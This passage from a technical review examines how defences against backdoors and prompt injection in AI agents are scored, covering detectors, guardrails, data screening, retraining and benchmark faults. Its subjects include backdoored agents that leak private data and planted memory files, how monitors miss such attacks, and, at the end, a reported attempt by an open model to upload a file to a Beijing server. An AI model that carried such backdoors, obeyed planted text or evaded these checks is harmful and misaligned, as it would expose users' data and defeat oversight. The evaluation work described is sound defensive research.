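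Another of the 13 detectors compares the model's internal state before and after a change of instruction. Its AUROC on Grounding was 0.947, the lowest of these three, but it caught 73.9% at the 1% target, much more than the distance test did.

At 0.5%, IDEA's average falls to 84.4%, and the simpler test does better on three of the five families. Because the threshold at 0.5% depends on only one or two clean scores, Kou and colleagues claim good detection only at 1%. Detection at 1% also depends on the amount of clean data. With 200 calibration steps instead of about 600 in total, IDEA caught 71.5% of Adaptive-Blend activations, compared with 88.3% with 400 steps.

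### The other detectors, and averages against worst cases

Seven of the 13 detectors look at the model's internal state, four alter the screenshot or the model's processing of it, and two measure how certain the model is of its action. The six in the last two groups caught less than 10% of activations in every family. Several of the 13 are adapted from methods for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so their failure here is not evidence that they fail in their original use.

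One of them, IBD-PSC, had an AUROC of 0.895 on Popup and 0.025 on TypeText. The second value means that triggered steps almost always looked *less* suspicious than clean ones, so reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.975. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that search for information, measures how far the AUROC is from 50% in either direction, which is a reasonable test of whether any signal exists. However, a defender who does not know the attack cannot use this signal, because reversing the scores would ruin the result on Popup.

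The best rival to IDEA by average TPR was a test of how much of the internal state falls outside the usual patterns. At the 1% target, it averaged 89.4% and IDEA averaged 97.2%. On the attack family it handled worst, the rival caught 58.0%, while IDEA caught 89.8% on its own worst family. The worst case is more relevant to a defender who does not know what to expect, because an average treats the five attacks as equally likely and an attacker can choose among them. The 89.8% figure covers only the five attacks that the researchers picked. They did not test an attacker who knows how IDEA works, and they claim no robustness against one.

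### Tests on victims the designers had not seen

Kou and colleagues settled on IDEA's formula after an earlier version scored a TPR of only 51.3% on Adaptive-Blend, so the results on the five families partly reflect how well they fitted the formula to known attacks. For a fairer test, they froze the code and then scored two more victims: the same small model with a new full-screen trigger, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B with a Grounding backdoor.

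| Detector (1% target) | New full-screen trigger | Grounding on OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| Earlier version of IDEA | 22.8% | 94.8% |
| Distance test | 99.8% | 30.1% |
| Region effect alone | 98.5% | 11.6% |

IDEA was not the best detector on either victim. The distance test did best on the first and the earlier version did best on the second, but each failed badly on the other. This suggests that IDEA is the safer choice for someone who does not know which attack to expect. However, the evidence is limited to two victims, and the second used a type of backdoor that the designers already knew.

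A separate set of tests used the Patch backdoor on three 7B models, with calibration and test steps that overlapped with the victims' training episodes. IDEA's FPR was above the 1% target on all three. On UI-TARS, IDEA caught 92.1% at an FPR of 2.3%, while the simpler distance test caught 100% at 1.3%.

In the first attempt at the full-screen test, the researchers forgot to resize the screenshots as they had in training, and the backdoor fired on none of the 1,000 triggered steps. TPR could not be calculated, because it counts only the steps where the backdoor fires as positives. Counting every triggered step as positive would have given a very low detection rate, even though there were no attacks to detect.

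### Controls for a detector

Kou and colleagues ran three controls. In one they showed triggers to a clean model, and in another to models backdoored by other attacks. The table gives the share of steps on which the model showed the behaviour the trigger was meant to cause, and the share on which IDEA raised an alarm at the 1% target.

| Model | Trigger shown | Obeyed | IDEA alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
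| Clean | TypeText | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Clean | Grounding | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Clean | Adaptive-Blend | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend victim | Patch | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| TypeText victim | Grounding | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Grounding victim | TypeText | 89.9% | 89.6% |

In the first four rows, IDEA raises alarms at close to its ordinary false-positive rate, so an odd image alone is not enough to trigger an alarm. The last row does not work as a control because the TypeText and Grounding attacks share an icon. The Grounding victim clicked that icon, as it had learned to do, so IDEA's alarms there were correct.

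The fifth row is harder to dismiss because the alarm rate was about six times the rate on that victim's clean steps, even though the backdoor hardly ever fired. IDEA also flagged 7.3% of the steps in the failed first attempt with the full-screen trigger, although the agent never obeyed the trigger. A trigger can apparently disturb a backdoored model without producing the attacker's action.

The remaining control, triggered steps that the victim ignored, has a similar problem. For Grounding, 89 of the 92 such steps were clicks on the trigger that landed too far from its centre to count, so alarms on them were not really false alarms.

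None of these controls covers a successful prompt injection, because the clean model almost never obeyed what it saw.

### From steps to episodes

A false-positive rate of 1% per step sounds low, but users experience whole tasks. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a clean episode of n steps is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate is 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 15-step task is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A person who gives an agent 100 such tasks would have to deal with a false alarm in about 14 of them. At the per-step rates Kou and colleagues measured, 0.6% to 0.8%, the chance is 9% to 11%.

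False alarms at different steps are probably not independent. IDEA's false alarms all fall on unusual screens, and it flags about one in seven of the clean steps that pass its first stage. An app with a strange layout might therefore set off several alarms in one episode, while other episodes have none. Gao gives limits that hold whatever the dependence. The false-alarm rate per episode is at least the rate per step and at most n times that rate, so here it is between 1% and 15%.

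Keeping false alarms to 1% of 15-step episodes would require a rate of about 0.067% per step, again assuming independence. Under the rule that Kou and colleagues used, setting a threshold this strict takes nearly 1,500 clean steps. IDEA's results at a rate of 0.5% suggest that it would also miss many more attacks at this threshold.

How many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. The share is called precision, and for an attack rate π it is

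precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes contain one triggered step each. With a TPR of 97.2%, IDEA would catch almost all of the attacks, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 139 of the 990 clean episodes. That is about 14 false alarms for each real one, and a reviewer who sees this ratio every day may start approving actions without looking.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found similar ratios for detectors of prompt injection. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were attacked. Precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were hard to tell from attacks. In the 11 evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, which makes precision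 look far better than it would be in use.

### ReAgent: asking the agent to check itself

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a detector that needs no access to the model's weights. It works with agents that write down a thought before each action. At each step, the agent's own language model checks whether the action fits the thought. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's instruction from the thoughts alone and compares it with the real one. For example, if a user asks the agent to search a file and the agent's thoughts include deleting files, the reconstructed instruction will not match.

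Li and colleagues planted backdoors in agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The agents ran operating-system commands, edited databases or shopped on the web. Each attack had two versions, one in which the agent's thought mentioned the malicious action and one in which it did not. The paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after detection, so a lower rate means better detection. The ranges below cover the three models.

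| Task | Where the attack is visible | ASR after detection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Thought and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Operating system | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Thought and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Web shopping | Thought and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Web shopping | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

Rephrasing the user's request, a defence tested for comparison, left an ASR of 46% to 99%. ReAgent is clearly better, but these figures do not convert directly into true-positive rates because the main comparison lists no ASR for an undefended agent. An ASR of 24% with the detector means it caught 76% of working attacks if every attack would have succeeded without it, but only 52% if half would have.

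IDEA's 1% false-positive rate is per step, while ReAgent's much higher rates are for whole tasks. Over 15 steps, IDEA's rate becomes about 14%, which is within ReAgent's range. The tests differ in too many other ways to say which detector is better. ReAgent gives a yes-or-no judgement without an adjustable threshold, so nobody can set it to a chosen false-positive rate. Li and colleagues tried replacing the judgement with standard measures of text similarity, which do allow a threshold, but these separated clean and backdoored cases poorly because often only a word or two differed.

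Some false alarms came from harmless differences in wording, such as "below $40.00" in the request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction. In one test, asking the model to explain each judgement lowered the FPR from 38% to 6% and the remaining ASR from 14% to 10%. The shopping attack was hard to detect because the backdoored agent always bought one brand of trainers, which is a valid response to a request for trainers.

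The method assumes that a backdoored agent keeps its general abilities and can explain its reasoning. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody would use an agent without those abilities. This assumption is demanding for some of the agents they tested, which completed as few as 10.4% of the operating-system tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest remaining ASR in five of the six rows above. GPT-4o, tested only on operating-system tasks, had a remaining ASR of 12% and an FPR of 6%. Both results are consistent with the check working better when the underlying model is more capable.

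Using a more capable model does not change the fact that the agent is checking itself. Kou and colleagues tried a cruder form of self-checking, in which they asked each victim model whether the screen or its own proposed action looked suspicious. The victims flagged 48.1% of triggered steps for the Popup attack and at most 2.8% for the other four attacks, with false alarms on at most 0.5% of clean steps. These were small models trained to operate phones, and they had no written thoughts to compare, so the result does not directly test ReAgent, but it does show that an agent can carry out an attack without flagging it as suspicious.

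ReAgent's second comparison is the more effective one when the agent's thoughts openly mention the malicious action, but it also comes late because it runs only after the task is finished. If the agent has deleted rows from a database by then, the alarm counts as a true positive even though it did not prevent the deletion.

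## How blocking, screening and retraining are scored

A detection rate does not measure how much harm a defence prevents, because an alarm can come too late. Some defences intervene directly by screening the training data, stopping a task partway through or retraining the model. Researchers score these by how often the attack still works and by the burden the defence puts on the user.

### What remains and what it costs

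The most direct measure is the attack success rate (ASR) with the defence in place. Many papers also report how far the defence lowered it:

Relative reduction = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × 100%

The matching cost is the drop in ordinary performance:

Loss of clean performance = clean performance before − clean performance after

A defence can also slow the agent down or require a person to review some of its actions.

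A large relative reduction can still leave a high attack success rate. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that lowered the success rate of attacks that falsify a document from 97.7% to 29.0%. The relative reduction is (97.7 − 29.0) ÷ 97.7, or about 70%, but an attacker with four independent tries would still succeed at least once about 75% of the time. With a starting rate of 10%, the same relative reduction would leave a rate of 3%.

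Relative reduction also depends on how ASR is counted. For the self-reflection defence against AgentGhost, it is 78% by exact match and 12.5% by type match. It is undefined if the attack never worked without the defence, and negative if the defence makes things worse. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes how a defence can make things worse. A system called SeClaw kept fuller records of the agent's activity as a protection, but the records exposed the agent's tool inputs whenever the model did not remove the sensitive parts itself.

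Many papers on backdoor defences don't report how the defence affects clean accuracy or how long it takes to run. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers, mostly on defences for image models. About 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Few reported running time. In the reviewers' experiments on ImageNet-1K, a large and difficult image collection, all but one of the defences either left ASR high or reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing. Either failure could look like a success if only one of the two figures were reported. The review also recommends testing each defence on a model without a backdoor, since a defender rarely knows whether a model has one.

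### Three entry points in one study

*Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, tests several kinds of defence on the same agents and tasks. It covers three of the entry points described earlier: poisoned training data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment in which a teacher agent collects examples. In the main tests, the attacker wants the agent to send private information to an outside server.

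The agents were small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They worked on customer-service tasks from τ-Bench (115 retail tasks or 25 airline tasks) and on 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite. The researchers ran each τ-Bench experiment three times and each WebArena-Lite experiment twice. They report task success (the share of tasks the agent completed) and ASR (the share in which it sent the data to the attacker's address).

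Task success is informative only when compared with the right baseline. On the retail tasks, the 7B Qwen agent completed 22.6% before any training and 41.7% after training on clean data. Versions trained on poisoned data completed between 35.4% and 39.1%, which is clearly better than the untrained model but slightly worse than the cleanly trained one. The gap from the cleanly trained model is small enough to be partly chance, and a developer without a clean copy of the data could not measure it.

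A backdoor with a different aim, sending the agent to another website, was much easier to notice. Its ASR was 69%, but task success was only 5% because an agent that leaves the site cannot finish the task.

In the poisoned-environment tests, the trigger was itself a prompt injection, so some agents would obey it without a backdoor. Training on the poisoned examples raised the share of tasks in which the agents obeyed it from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.65% on the web tasks. A defence that removed the backdoor completely could therefore still leave an attack success rate (ASR) of around 41% on the web tasks, and a score of zero would mean the defence had also stopped the injection.

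### Screening the training data

Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four guardrail models, which are general-purpose safety models that flag harmful or suspicious content. Each cell of the table gives the true-positive rate on poisoned examples, then the false-positive rate on clean ones.

| Screening model | Poisoned data, web | Poisoned data, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
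|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard on the web data from the poisoned environment was the only combination that did well. Those examples contain an openly hostile instruction, which a safety model has some chance of recognising, whereas the trigger in the directly poisoned data looks like ordinary text.

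GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench examples because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. It appears to have flagged fewer poisoned examples than clean ones, partly because of how the environment test was scored. A poisoned example counted as caught only if the model flagged the exact turn containing the hostile text, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a turn with personal details instead. This scoring is a fair test of whether the model detects the attack, but it undercounts the poisoned examples a developer would remove by discarding every flagged conversation. Doing so would also remove about half of the clean data.

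The number of poisoned examples left after screening matters more than the share removed. By removing 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned web examples, AprielGuard would leave about 380. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for the attack to work, but they did not test this by training an agent on the screened data. In their tests with directly poisoned web data, the attack went from barely working to working almost every time as the number of poisoned examples roughly doubled, and 380 falls inside that range. Those tests also used a different trigger, so the ASR after screening could be low or close to 100%.

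### Guardrails that stop a task

The researchers also ran two guardrails, Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaFirewall (a collection of security filters), while the agent worked. Each inspected what the agent read and did, and ended the task if it found something malicious. The table shows results for 7B and 8B agents.

| Entry point and tasks | ASR, no guardrail | ASR, LlamaFirewall | ASR, Granite Guardian | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, LlamaFirewall | Task success, Granite Guardian |
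|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, τ-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Poisoned data, web | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Poisoned environment, τ-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| Poisoned environment, web | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% | 16.3% | 15.2% | 15.5% |

The largest relative reduction in the table is about 8%, for LlamaFirewall in the last row. The guardrails did little harm to normal use, however. On the retail tasks, LlamaFirewall wrongly stopped between 0.3% and 3.2% of runs. Task success for one cleanly trained 3B agent fell from 36.8% to 32.2% with LlamaFirewall on, but only 2.0% of its runs were wrongly stopped, so more than half of that drop must be ordinary variation.

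LlamaFirewall had a larger effect in a side test of agents trained on retail tasks and run on airline tasks. It lowered a 3B agent's ASR from 54.6% to 36.8%, but the ASR of the 7B agent trained on the same data stayed at about 98% to 99%. The backdoor had carried over to the new tasks less reliably in the 3B agent, so the drop isn't good evidence that the guardrail would help against a firmly learned backdoor.

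Boisvert and colleagues attribute the failures to guardrails that check each input or output in isolation. A customer-service agent has legitimate reasons to pass on a customer's details, so a guardrail can't tell whether a particular transfer is legitimate without the user's request and the earlier steps. The filters they switched on checked for problems such as prompt injection, insecure code and unethical content. None compared the agent's action with the user's request, so the results provide little evidence about guardrails that do.

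### A check on the weights

For base models with a backdoor, the study tested Watch the Weights, a published method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It measures how strongly the model's internal activity follows those directions on clean tasks, then flags any task where the activity falls outside the usual range.

The check flagged 100% of triggered tasks on both benchmarks. It also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of clean web tasks. If one τ-Bench task in 100 contained a trigger, the check would raise about 96 false alarms for each correct one, only slightly fewer than the 99 it would raise by flagging every task.

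The cause was the data used to define "usual". For τ-Bench, most of it was general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. For the web tasks, it came from separate browsing records, though from the same websites. The method might do much better with clean data that closely match the agent's real work, but Boisvert and colleagues did not test that. A company that downloads a model and immediately uses it for something new may not have such data.

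### Further training

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by taking models trained on heavily poisoned data and training them further on clean data only. On τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 were airline tasks like those in the test, and ASR stayed above 90%. On the web tasks, they used a clean version of the original training data, which should be close to ideal for a defender, and ASR stayed at 100%. Task success improved at first in both cases.

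A cheaper form of training, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, also left ASR at 100% on τ-Bench.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for completing them, gave the clearest contrast between task success and ASR. The starting model had learned from data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. After three rounds of practice on 200 clean tasks, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

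Training on clean data does not discourage the backdoor behaviour, because the trigger never appears. Even if the trigger did appear, a reward for task completion would not penalise an agent that leaks data and then completes the task. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding or penalising each intermediate step, but have not tried it.

Clean training sometimes helps. In the VisualTrap tests described earlier, it halved ASR when the backdoor was only in the language part of the model. The clean fine-tuning tests in *Malice in Agentland* used an unusually large share of poisoned training data, a quarter or half, which probably made the backdoor harder to remove. The reinforcement-learning test used a more realistic share, but it covered only one model and one benchmark.

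### Scoring defences for stored state

A backdoor in an agent's files or memory needs a different test, because blocking one harmful action does not delete what the attacker planted. In an example from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a skill file led an agent to save passwords and similar secrets in its memory. In the next session, after a restart, the agent displayed them in response to a harmless request to check its settings. A test would have to cover both sessions to catch both the disclosure and the write that made it possible.

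ClawTrojan, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, therefore scores both the write that plants the backdoor and the later harmful action. It contains 23 harmless control tasks and 339 attacks on an agent that works with local files and is modelled on the open-source program OpenClaw. The attacks have 919 harmful stages in total, called "steps" in the paper, and each stage can involve up to 12 turns. An AI judge labels each stage as compromised, partial, safe or invalid. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of valid stages that were compromised, and the full-chain ASR is the share of attacks in which every harmful stage was compromised.

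The next table gives the results for three undefended models and for GPT-5.4 with seven defences. The relative reduction is calculated from the stage ASR.

| Model or defence | Stage ASR | Relative reduction | Full-chain ASR | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no defence | 95.5% | – | 89.1% | 1.1% | 43.0 s |
| GLM-5.1, no defence | 90.1% | – | 76.7% | 0.0% | 62.3 s |
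| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no defence | 88.0% | – | 74.3% | 0.0% | 35.2 s |
| ClawKeeper | 94.3% | 1% | 86.1% | 2.2% | 18.8 s |
| StruQ | 93.8% | 2% | 85.5% | 1.1% | 27.9 s |
| MELON | 92.6% | 3% | 83.8% | 2.2% | 30.1 s |
| PromptShield-1B | 91.2% | 5% | 81.4% | 8.7% | 18.0 s |
| PromptShield-8B | 88.7% | 7% | 77.9% | 3.3% | 18.5 s |
| CaMeL | 74.3% | 22% | 52.5% | 5.4% | 16.4 s |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 83% | 5.9% | 13.0% | 31.0 s |

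The weakest five defences mostly examine the current prompt or the next action, which usually looks harmless in these attacks. CaMeL restricts where data may flow and does somewhat better. DASGuard, Tan and colleagues' own defence, looks for instruction-like text in sensitive files, traces its source, and removes or blocks it if the source is untrusted. Without the labels that record each text's source, the attack success rate returned to 92.7%, so DASGuard would do little for an agent program that cannot track where text came from.

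Undefended GPT-5.4 has a high ASR partly because the researchers used it to develop the attacks. They tried each attack on GPT-5.4, repaired those that failed and then checked them on GLM-5.1. They did not use DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this process, so its 88.0% ASR is better evidence that the attacks work on other models. The researchers' selections from two established prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, could not have measured how well defences work on GPT-5.4, because its ASR on them was zero even without a defence.

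DASGuard's full-chain ASR of 5.9% counts an attack as successful only if every stage succeeds. It is not the attacker's chance of doing harm, because an attacker may need only the last stage to succeed. Each stage also starts from its own saved copy of the workspace, so a late stage can contain planted text that the defence would have blocked earlier. This helps test the later action separately, but the result differs from that of one continuous run.

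A case is labelled "partial" if the defence stopped the main harmful action but left something unsafe behind. Partial cases do not count towards ASR, so the share of stages that end with a clean workspace may be well below the 84% that DASGuard's ASR seems to imply. If the backdoor is in stored state, what is left behind could matter in a later session.

DASGuard also has the highest false-alarm rate on clean tasks, at 12 of 92 stages (13.0%). With so few stages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Tan and colleagues propose sending these cases to the user and describe the burden as small. But clean tasks have four stages on average, and about 43% of four-stage tasks would be interrupted at least once if alarms were independent. Ordinary work might be interrupted less often, because the clean tasks deliberately include some that look suspicious.

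The times don't show how much delay each defence adds, because GPT-5.4 was faster with every defence than without one. Stopping an attack may end a run early. Comparing times on clean tasks alone would show how much longer users have to wait.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Malice in Agentland* and ClawTrojan test defences only against attacks chosen in advance. This shows how a defence performs against those attacks and similar ones, but an attacker who knows the defence can look for whatever it handles worst. Suppose a defence always stops nine of ten equally common attacks and never stops the tenth. Its ASR on the whole set is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the gap will use only the tenth and succeed every time.

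Research on prompt injection shows that a defence can do well against fixed attacks but much worse against attacks adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against both kinds. Several of those that did best against fixed attacks, including MELON, had an ASR of up to 50% against adapted ones. The test used 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so 50% is not an estimate for attacks in general.

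About 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker who adapts. The result of a test with an adaptive attacker still depends on the skill and effort of whoever plays that role. Someone with more time may get past a defence that the researchers could not, so the ASR they measure is a minimum for a determined attacker. This figure is most useful when the paper states what the attacker knew and how many attempts were allowed.

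Tests with fixed attacks are more conclusive when a defence fails than when it succeeds. The guardrails in *Malice in Agentland* let nearly every attack through even though nobody had adapted the attacks to them, and an attacker who did adapt would do at least as well. DASGuard's 15.8% is weaker evidence because Tan and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

Some flaws in a test would stay hidden even with a stronger attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined what a guardrail was allowed to read while researchers scored it. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the text in one internal slot determined whether the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none.

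## Errors that make a test measure the wrong thing

A fault in a test can shift the result as much as a good defence does, and the figure can still look ordinary. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found four such faults. Backdoor tests can have the same faults, because they also depend on delivering a signal to the agent and defining what counts as success.

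### Attacks that never reach the agent

Each case in the audited benchmark described where to put the attacker's text, such as in a file or an email. The program that planted the text recognised only four exact descriptions. For any other description, it planted nothing and gave no warning, so 39 of the 43 attacks (91%) never reached the agent. The program still counted all 43 as attack trials.

Missing attacks would normally make an agent look safer. With correct scoring and otherwise harmless files, the highest possible attack success rate (ASR) would have been 4 out of 43, or 9.3%. But in this benchmark, the default content itself contained a crude attack. The agent saw that same text dozens of times, so the published rates measured its response to one attack instead of 43 different ones.

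Shaw's replacement program requires an exact address for each planted text and stops before the run if the address does not exist. It also rejects a case if the task never requires the agent to read the planted text, or if the attacker's goal depends on a tool the agent lacks. Such a goal would give every agent an ASR of zero.

A valid address does not prove that the agent read the text, so Shaw also checked the record of each run and found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, opened the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks. A backdoor test also needs to check that the trigger arrives in the right form. Kou and colleagues' backdoor never fired when they forgot to resize the screenshots.

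### Counting a tool's name as a successful attack

The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever it used the tool for. Suppose the user asks an agent to look up some suppliers in a database, and the attacker wants it to fetch the suppliers' bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores the attacker and does only what the user asked would still count as hijacked, because both tasks need a database query.

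Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The first checked only the name of the tool called, and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.7% (56 runs). The second also checked the details of each call, such as the address an email went to, and gave an ASR of 1.2% (3 runs). So 53 of the 56 successes under the first rule were false. Applying the first rule to clean runs would also have exposed the fault, because it would have reported successful attacks when there was no attacker.

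Together, the two faults led the audited benchmark to report an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, or 27 of 43 attacks. Only 4 attacks had reached the model, so at least 23 of the counted successes came from cases where the intended attack was missing. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model completed the user's part of the task in 72% of those cases, so inaction alone does not explain the result. However, the corrected test used subtler attacks than the crude default text, and Shaw does not conclude that the model would resist a cruder or better-adapted attack.

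### Blaming the defence for other failures

The third fault affected the false-rejection rate, which is meant to be the share of harmless tasks that a defence wrongly blocks. All the tasks shared a handful of emails and files and one database table. When a task needed a file that did not exist, the program counted the resulting error as a false rejection. It also counted a false rejection when a model could not call tools at all.

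A run without any defence exposes this fault, because nothing is there to block the agent. The audited benchmark's undefended agent already had a high false-rejection rate. A short test of basic ability also helps. Gemma 4 12B had a false-rejection rate of 100% on the benchmark, but it called tools correctly on all ten of Shaw's trivial tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, and Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable because an agent that cannot act will not carry out an attack either.

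Shaw's own correction lowers the rate from 10.3% to 6.7% but does not fully solve the problem, because the main results still count every harmless task that the agent leaves incomplete as a false rejection. Undefended GPT-5.6 Terra therefore has a "false-rejection rate" of 7.7% (4 of 52 tasks), although nothing could have rejected its actions. With a second AI model as judge, the rate is 11.5% (6 of 52), a difference of only two tasks. The judge's individual decisions are better evidence that it is too strict, because it blocked 6% of legitimate calls.

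The audited benchmark's fourth fault was that it kept only overall percentages, so nobody could find the other three faults without comparing its code with its data. Shaw's program saves every tool call, its details and result, any decision to block it, and the agent's final answer. These records made it possible to score the 258 runs twice. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it is unknown how common these faults are in others.

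### Runs that settle nothing

If an agent times out before it reaches a screen with a trigger, the attack has not succeeded, but no defence has stopped it, and the same agent might obey the trigger on the next try. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) sets rules for such cases in tests of agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An attack counts as prevented only if the harmful effect is absent and there is evidence of why, such as a refusal or a request still waiting for approval. A timeout, an unexpected crash, a failed start or an unmet precondition makes the run inconclusive.

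One of Liu's 18 scripted attacks tries to reuse an approval that the system has already accepted once, so the test works only if the system first accepts a legitimate approval. One security configuration declined every approval request, including the legitimate first one, which left nothing to reuse. Liu scored this attack as inconclusive, and the other 17 as 3 successful and 14 prevented. Counting it as prevented would have credited the configuration with stopping an attack that never began. Because it refused every approval, the configuration could complete only 14 of 25 legitimate tasks.

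Inconclusive runs can also distort a comparison between defences. In a live test, Liu ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with no control and with two controls that block unauthorised calls. The table gives totals for the sessions that contained an attack.

| Control | Attack sessions | Inconclusive | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Access-control list | 33 | 6 | 0 |
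| HCP, Liu's own system | 29 | 7 | 0 |

About 7% of sessions were inconclusive without a control, compared with 18% and 24% with one. Chance could explain the difference in samples this small. But a control that refuses calls may also lead an agent to retry until it hits a limit, and a tester who counted those sessions as prevented attacks would give the control credit for making the task fail.

If all seven inconclusive HCP sessions had ended in a successful attack, HCP's ASR would have been 24%, higher than the 13% with no control. That is unlikely, because HCP blocked every attack call it received. Readers can work out this upper limit only if a paper lists inconclusive runs separately.

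Discarding runs that fail or time out can hide a real attack. If a backdoor slows the agent down, like the one in *SlowBA*, a timeout may be what the attacker wanted. Under Liu's rules, an attack still counts as a success if the run fails after the harmful effect occurs, for example by timing out.

A complete run can also leave a defence untested. GPT-6.1 Sol received the planted text in 141 of 144 attack sessions and never attempted the attacker's goal, even with no control in place. Liu reports no blocking rate for that model because neither control had anything to block.

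### Edits that change the task

To test an agent, researchers have to change something in its surroundings, and the change can alter the task itself. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice to payee A. If an attacker adds a note to the invoice asking for payment to B, the right payee is still A, and the test is valid. If the tester instead replaces A with B in the invoice's trusted record, an agent that pays B is following that record, but the scoring rule still counts the payment as a successful attack.

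Shahriyar and colleagues measured how much this matters with 64 office tasks, each with ten valid attack notes and two edits that changed the task. They ran four small open models on every version, then scored the stored runs under different rules for which versions to include. One common rule accepts an edit if the text's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) stays close to the original's. Under one such rule, Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks, but valid attacks succeeded on only 26. On the other 38, every apparent success came from an edit that had changed the task.

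The similarity rule fails because swapping one name for another can change the task while barely changing the text, whereas adding a hostile note changes the text more. Across four embedding models, similarity rules accepted 75% to 100% of the task-changing edits and rejected 24% to 45% of the valid notes.

Testers sometimes check an edited task by replaying a saved solution, but this is unreliable too. It gave the wrong answer in half of 96 constructed cases. The saved solution failed in 32 cases that the agent could still have completed by another approved route, and it worked in 16 where the task had changed.

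Shahriyar and colleagues propose writing down in advance which facts define the task, which edits are allowed and what counts as completing it. A program then checks each edited version before any agent runs. For the invoice, the amount, the currency and the payee are fixed, and only the note may change. A trigger that covered the only "save" button on a screenshot would fail this check, because even an agent without a backdoor could not finish the task.

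The problem also occurs in AgentDojo, where one of the fields the attacker can edit holds the name of a chat channel. Editing it can change which channel the task is about. Liu's two controls denied 40 calls that did not serve the attacker. Channel names accounted for 10 of these, mostly in tasks where the attacker could edit the name. Some of the apparent excessive blocking may therefore come from the benchmark.

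### The Qwen upload attempt

In the tests so far, researchers planted the backdoors or hostile text themselves. In October 2026, a widely used model did something unexplained, which raised the harder question of whether it had a backdoor at all. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from Alibaba, tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test.

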